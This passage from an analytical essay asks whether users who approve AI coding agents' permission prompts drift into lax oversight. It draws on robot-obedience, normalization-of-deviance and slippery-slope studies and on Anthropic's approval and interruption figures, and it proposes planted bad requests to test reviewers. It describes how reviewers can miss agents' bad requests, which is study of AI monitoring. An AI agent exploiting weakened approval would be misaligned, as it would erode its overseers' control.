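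The experiment that comes closest to combining Milgram's procedure with modern machines put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's role. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compared 20 people who received orders from the robot with 20 who received them from a professor. The study used Burger's shortened procedure and excluded volunteers who might have known how Milgram's experiment worked.

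In both the robot group and the professor group, 18 of the 20 people pressed all ten switches. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that both people who defied the robot refused at the eighth switch. The two who defied the professor refused at the seventh and ninth switches.

That shows that people will follow a robot through the early part of the shock series, but not that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With groups this small, the results are compatible with a true difference in obedience of about 21 percentage points in either direction, and nearly everyone obeys in this procedure anyway. Participants also knew that the university had put the robot there, so they may have been obeying the university.

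Robots have been less effective than humans at keeping people at dull work. In a University of Manitoba study, 46 per cent of participants kept working for a robot and 86 per cent for a man, according to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap in a tedious task, where obedience was 63 per cent with a robot and 75 per cent with a human. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Differences between robots and humans could show up more easily in both studies than in the shortened shock procedure.

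Maj told Science in Poland that people are willing to inflict more and more pain when a robot escalates its demands. But everyone in the experiment faced the same rising series, so the results can't show whether the escalation made them more willing.

Obeying a robot also differs from granting it autonomy. People who obeyed the robot carried out its instructions themselves, whereas a user answering a permission prompt keeps formal authority over what the machine may do. Refusing a prompt defies nobody, so if people at Yale continued mainly to avoid a clash with the experimenter, that motive should be weak here. The user also agrees to something less definite than Milgram's teachers did. Passi and Singh note that giving an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. A teacher who pressed the tenth switch agreed to one shock of 150 volts, but a developer who grants access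 to a database agrees to actions that nobody has listed.

Both cases involve trust in a machine's competence. Hawkins argues that AI gets its authority mainly from seeming to know more than its user, and that the user is rarely expert enough to check. Science in Poland mentions an evacuation study in which most people followed a robot's choice of escape route into a dark room with no visible exit. They presumably wanted to get out and thought the robot knew how.

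A machine may even be more persuasive without a position of authority. *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, from the University of Toronto, describes an experiment in which a robot called Pepper helped 32 volunteers with simple tasks such as memorising a sequence. Pepper had more influence when the researchers presented it as a helper than when they presented it as the experimenter. A coding agent also acts as a helper. Advice on a memory task is very different from a request for access to live systems, but the study is a reason not to assume that people can easily resist requests from a subordinate machine.

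### Drift without an experimenter

A rival analogy, "normalization of deviance", requires no authority figure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term for what happens when an organisation relaxes its safety rules, suffers no harm, and comes to treat the looser practice as normal. Her work is a well-known partial explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) discusses. Willison himself worries that people won't take certain security holes in AI systems seriously until someone exploits one and causes a headline-making loss.

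Vaughan's idea fits the developer better in one important respect. The developer goes on because nothing seems to have gone wrong, whereas people at Yale went on despite growing signs that they were hurting someone.

The two analogies also imply different responses to a serious failure. If repeated success has made a loose practice seem safe, a visible failure should lead people to tighten it. If people need to justify their earlier approvals, as Milgram thought his participants needed to justify their earlier shocks, some should defend the agent and leave its access unchanged. A company that records who approved what could check which happened after an incident.

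## What do people do when they approve one step after another?

Psychologists have also run experiments on people who, like a user answering permission prompts, only judge what someone else does. The best-known experiment compared gradual change with sudden change, which Milgram never did. It seemed to show that people approve more when the change is gradual, but one of its two authors no longer stands by it.

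### The penny jars

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked whether people accept someone else's cheating more readily when it grows slowly. They had in mind an accountant who signs a client's financial statements each year as the client stretches the rules a little further.

In the first of the four studies, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. In the main part of the study, each person judged 16 estimates, and the jar always held about $10.

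Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14 in round 11. The others saw the estimates climb by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in round 11. From that round on, both groups judged identical estimates. Before it, the gradual group had seen seven estimates that were more than 10 per cent too high, starting with $11.21 for a jar that held $10.01.

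Approvers earned 4 per cent of every estimate they accepted and nothing for one they rejected, so they had a reason to let high estimates through. But the computer checked one decision in ten, and took $5 from anyone who had approved an estimate outside the permitted range. If approvers kept their 4 per cent even when caught, someone who knowingly approved a false $14 estimate could expect to gain

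0.04 × $14 − 0.10 × $5 = $0.56 − $0.50 = $0.06.

They therefore had almost no financial reason to prefer either answer. In later studies, Gino and Bazerman changed the payment to see whether the groups would still differ.

| Study | What earned the approver money | Approved about $14, gradual group | Approved about $14, abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (76 people) | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
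| 2 (74 people) | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
| 3 (73 people) | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3 (75 other people) | Nothing, as the fee was fixed | 31% | 16% |
| 4 (65 people) | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

The gradual group approved more of the false estimates in every study, even the fourth, where participants earned a dollar for each correct judgement. The abrupt group rejected the first false estimate more often than the gradual group did, even though they had just seen ten accurate estimates in a row, which should have given them more reason to trust the next one.

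### Did the approvers notice?

Gino and Bazerman thought that people partly fail to notice slow changes. Their evidence was the third study, in which the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds on average, against 7.4). Afterwards, participants completed word fragments such as "F R _ _ _", which could become "fraud" or "fruit", and the gradual group produced fewer words about dishonesty.

The second study suggests that most approvers did notice. After round 12, participants stopped approving estimates and made their own, and they were paid only if they came within 10 per cent of the truth. In the next round, the gradual group estimated $11.38 on average and the abrupt group $10.19, so the slow climb had shifted people's judgement a little. But many in the gradual group had apparently signed a statement they didn't believe. In round 12, 59 per cent of them had approved an estimate of $14,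 which is within 10 per cent of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73. If the group's own estimates followed a normal distribution, only about a fifth of them thought it held that much.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a smooth drift. In the first study, 26 per cent of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, when it rose by 40 cents as before, and 61 per cent did so in round 12, when it moved by one cent. Perhaps they disliked any increase and relaxed once the estimates stopped rising. Each round also had its own photograph, so the jar may have looked emptier in round 11. Approval rates for the earlier rounds would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports them only from round 11 onwards.

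### A result its co-author no longer stands by

Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where their joint data came from. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he lacks what he would need to reproduce the published numbers.

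In 2025 Gino became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025), after accusations of research misconduct, which she denies. In his statement, Bazerman doesn't accuse anyone of altering the penny-jar data. But he could neither reproduce the result nor check it, which is reason enough not to use the percentages in the table to estimate how much gradual change affects approvers.

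The replication may have missed a modest effect. But the four studies had seemed to supply evidence that the argument about AI autonomy lacked, because they randomly assigned people to gradual or sudden change and asked them only to approve. Without those studies, the argument has to rely on experiments about people's own misconduct.

### Small temptations before large ones

*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested whether small chances to cheat make people more willing to take large ones. Gino co-wrote a magazine article about the research, *How unethical behavior becomes habit*, but she is not one of the paper's four authors.

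The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of the experiments, in which 73 students solved maths problems in three rounds. After each round they marked their own answers and paid themselves in cash from an envelope. A hidden code on the sheets let the researchers work out later who had taken too much. The students fell into three groups, which differed only in what a correct answer was worth:

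| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | nothing | nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The gradual group cheated at about double the rate of the others. Big Think quotes figures from the magazine article showing that 60 per cent of the gradual group cheated in the last round, compared with about 30 per cent of the abrupt group.

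Including the constant group makes the result more informative than comparing only the gradual and abrupt groups. Students in the constant group had as many chances to cheat as those in the gradual group, so if practice were enough, they should have cheated as much. The gradual group differed in that its first temptation was small.

The later steps may have added little, however. Half of the gradual group already cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and that share rose by only ten percentage points as the reward grew tenfold. Starting small seems to have mattered mainly because it got people to cheat at all, just as the 15-volt switch may have mainly served to get teachers to give a first shock.

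The experiment was also small. If the 73 students were split evenly, 14 or 15 people in the gradual group and about seven in the abrupt group cheated in the last round. By Fisher's exact test, a gap of that size would arise by chance between 4 and 8 per cent of the time, depending on how the percentages were rounded.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments with the opposite result. Participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so right away than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. According to the paper, the slippery slope is the most common explanation of how severe corruption emerges, but researchers had barely tested it.

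The two sets of experiments used different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A student who takes a few dollars too many from an envelope can blame careless marking, and 25 cents is easy to excuse, whereas someone who pays a bribe knows from the start that it is a bribe. People may also find it easier to excuse one large lapse than a series of small ones. Whatever the reason, people don't always go further by small steps, so there is no general law of drift in misconduct that we could apply to AI.

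*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) mentions another pattern in repeated temptations, the cheat-at-the-end effect, in which people wait until the last opportunity to cheat. This could have raised cheating in the third round of the maths experiment, but all three groups knew that round was the last, so the effect doesn't readily explain why the gradual group cheated more.

In one experiment, Welsh and his colleagues prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. A permission prompt could similarly state what the action might damage. This may not work as well, because the maths students knew they were cheating, while a user who approves a request usually thinks it is fine.

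### What 93 per cent approval can mean

Approvals of AI agents leave a record, so researchers can study a very large number of real decisions, which Milgram's successors can't. Anthropic reported in a 2026 post on Claude Code's auto mode that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company was reporting on its own users, so outsiders can't easily check the number.

A 93 per cent approval rate does not necessarily mean that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve exactly that share if 7 per cent of requests deserved refusal. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them bad, and three users each refuse 70 requests. All three have a 93 per cent approval rate, whether or not they refused the bad ones.

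| Reviewer | Approves | Bad requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 930 | 70 | 0 |
| Catches half the bad ones and refuses 35 harmless ones | 930 | 35 | 35 |
| Refuses 7 per cent at random | 930 | about 5 | about 65 |

A careful reviewer and one who hasn't read a word can have the same approval rate. In general,

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b × m,

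where b is the share of requests that deserve refusal, f is the share of good requests the user refuses, and m is the share of bad requests the user approves. Drift would show up as a rise in m. The company observes only the approval rate, and many combinations of the other three numbers produce the same one.

A rising approval rate is no easier to interpret. If approvals rise from 85 to 93 per cent over a user's first year, the agent may have improved, or the user may have learnt to give it clearer tasks, so that bad requests fell from 15 to 7 per cent and the user still rejects them all. But it may also be that 15 per cent of requests are still bad and the user now approves more than half of them.

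A user may have become less strict even if their approval rate stays at 93 per cent. Users can tell an agent to stop asking about kinds of action they consider safe, which removes the easiest requests from the record. A user who is as strict as before should then refuse a larger share of the requests that remain.

### Experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code by how often they have used it. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with about 5 per cent for newer users.

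The two figures together fit a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If people were simply habituating and caring less and less, we would expect them to interrupt less often.

But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more careful supervision. People who answer every prompt can stop a bad action by refusing it, while people who have turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. The extra interruptions may make up for all of the lost refusals or only some of them. People also interrupt an agent for harmless reasons, such as having thought of a better way to do the task. To know whether supervision has improved, we would need to know how many serious mistakes each group missed.

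Sorting may also account for part of the difference, as it did at the 150-volt point. People who distrust coding agents probably give them up early, so those who reach several hundred sessions were perhaps always more willing to use automatic approval. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out how much they changed.

### How to tell earned trust from drift

The most direct way to measure m is to plant requests that the user should refuse and count how many she approves. The test runs in a copy of the project, where the planted requests can do no damage. Airport security managers test screeners in a similar way, by hiding fake weapons in luggage. If the user's approval rate rises while she still catches the planted requests, the agent has probably earned her trust. If she catches fewer of them over time, she has become a worse reviewer, whatever the reason.

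A researcher would need about 40 planted bad requests per group, ideally each shown to a different user, to reliably tell a group that catches 80 per cent of bad requests from one that catches 50 per cent. Waiting for the agent's own mistakes would be much slower. If 7 per cent of its requests were bad, it would take about 570 prompts to produce 40 bad ones, and somebody would have to work out afterwards which ones they were.

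Planted requests would show whether people have become less careful, but not whether small steps made them so. For that, a company could randomly assign new users to three groups and offer each group the same thing, access to live systems without approval of each action:

- **Gradual:** users get more autonomy in stages over six weeks, and then the offer.
- **Late jump:** users approve every action for six weeks, and then get the offer.
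- **Early jump:** users get the offer on the first day.

If users accept because they have learnt that the agent is reliable, the gradual and late-jump groups should accept about equally often, and both more often than the early-jump group. If small steps take people further than experience alone would, the gradual group should accept more often than the late-jump group. Unlike the late-jump group, the gradual group would have seen how the agent behaves unattended. That is real evidence about the agent, so the researchers should give the late-jump group a report of the same behaviour.

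Researchers could also vary how many mistakes the agent makes, again where mistakes can do no harm. Users whose trust depends on the agent's record should accept less often when the record is worse. If the gradual group accepted just as often with a poor agent as with a good one, while the late-jump group accepted less often with the poor one, that would be strong evidence of drift.

An AI company could test the effect of small steps better than anyone has been able to with a shock machine. With about 170 users in each group, it would detect a difference between 50 and 65 per cent acceptance four times out of five. That is a lot of people for a psychology laboratory, but very few for a company with a widely used product. The test also wouldn't require participants to believe that they were hurting anyone.

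### When a company stops

Companies also extend autonomy in stages when they decide what a new model may do inside the company and whether to release it. Two decisions by OpenAI in 2026 show that companies can stop partway. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July, describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and later restored it with monitoring. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

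Whether these were breaks in the series or pauses within it depends on what followed. A teacher at Yale who stopped to ask about the learner, heard "Please continue" and pressed the next switch had only paused, because nothing about the situation had changed. OpenAI added monitoring before it restored the model's autonomy, which puts this case somewhere between a pause and a break. The more of the model's serious mistakes the monitoring catches, the closer this case is to a break.

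The outcome of the shelved release is still unknown. If OpenAI fixes what the tests revealed and releases the model once it passes them, the company will have delayed a step until it had better grounds for taking it. If it relaxes its standard and releases much the same model, that will look more like drift, and the delay will have made little difference. OpenAI could make the two cases easier to tell apart by publishing what counts as a pass before it tests the model again.

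Both decisions at least show that people who have approved many earlier steps can refuse the next one. The people who refused seem to have been responding to something new, as many of Milgram's participants were. But decisions to go ahead make the news less often than decisions to stop, so to judge whether a company drifts, we would also need to know about the times its staff saw a similar warning and approved the next step anyway.
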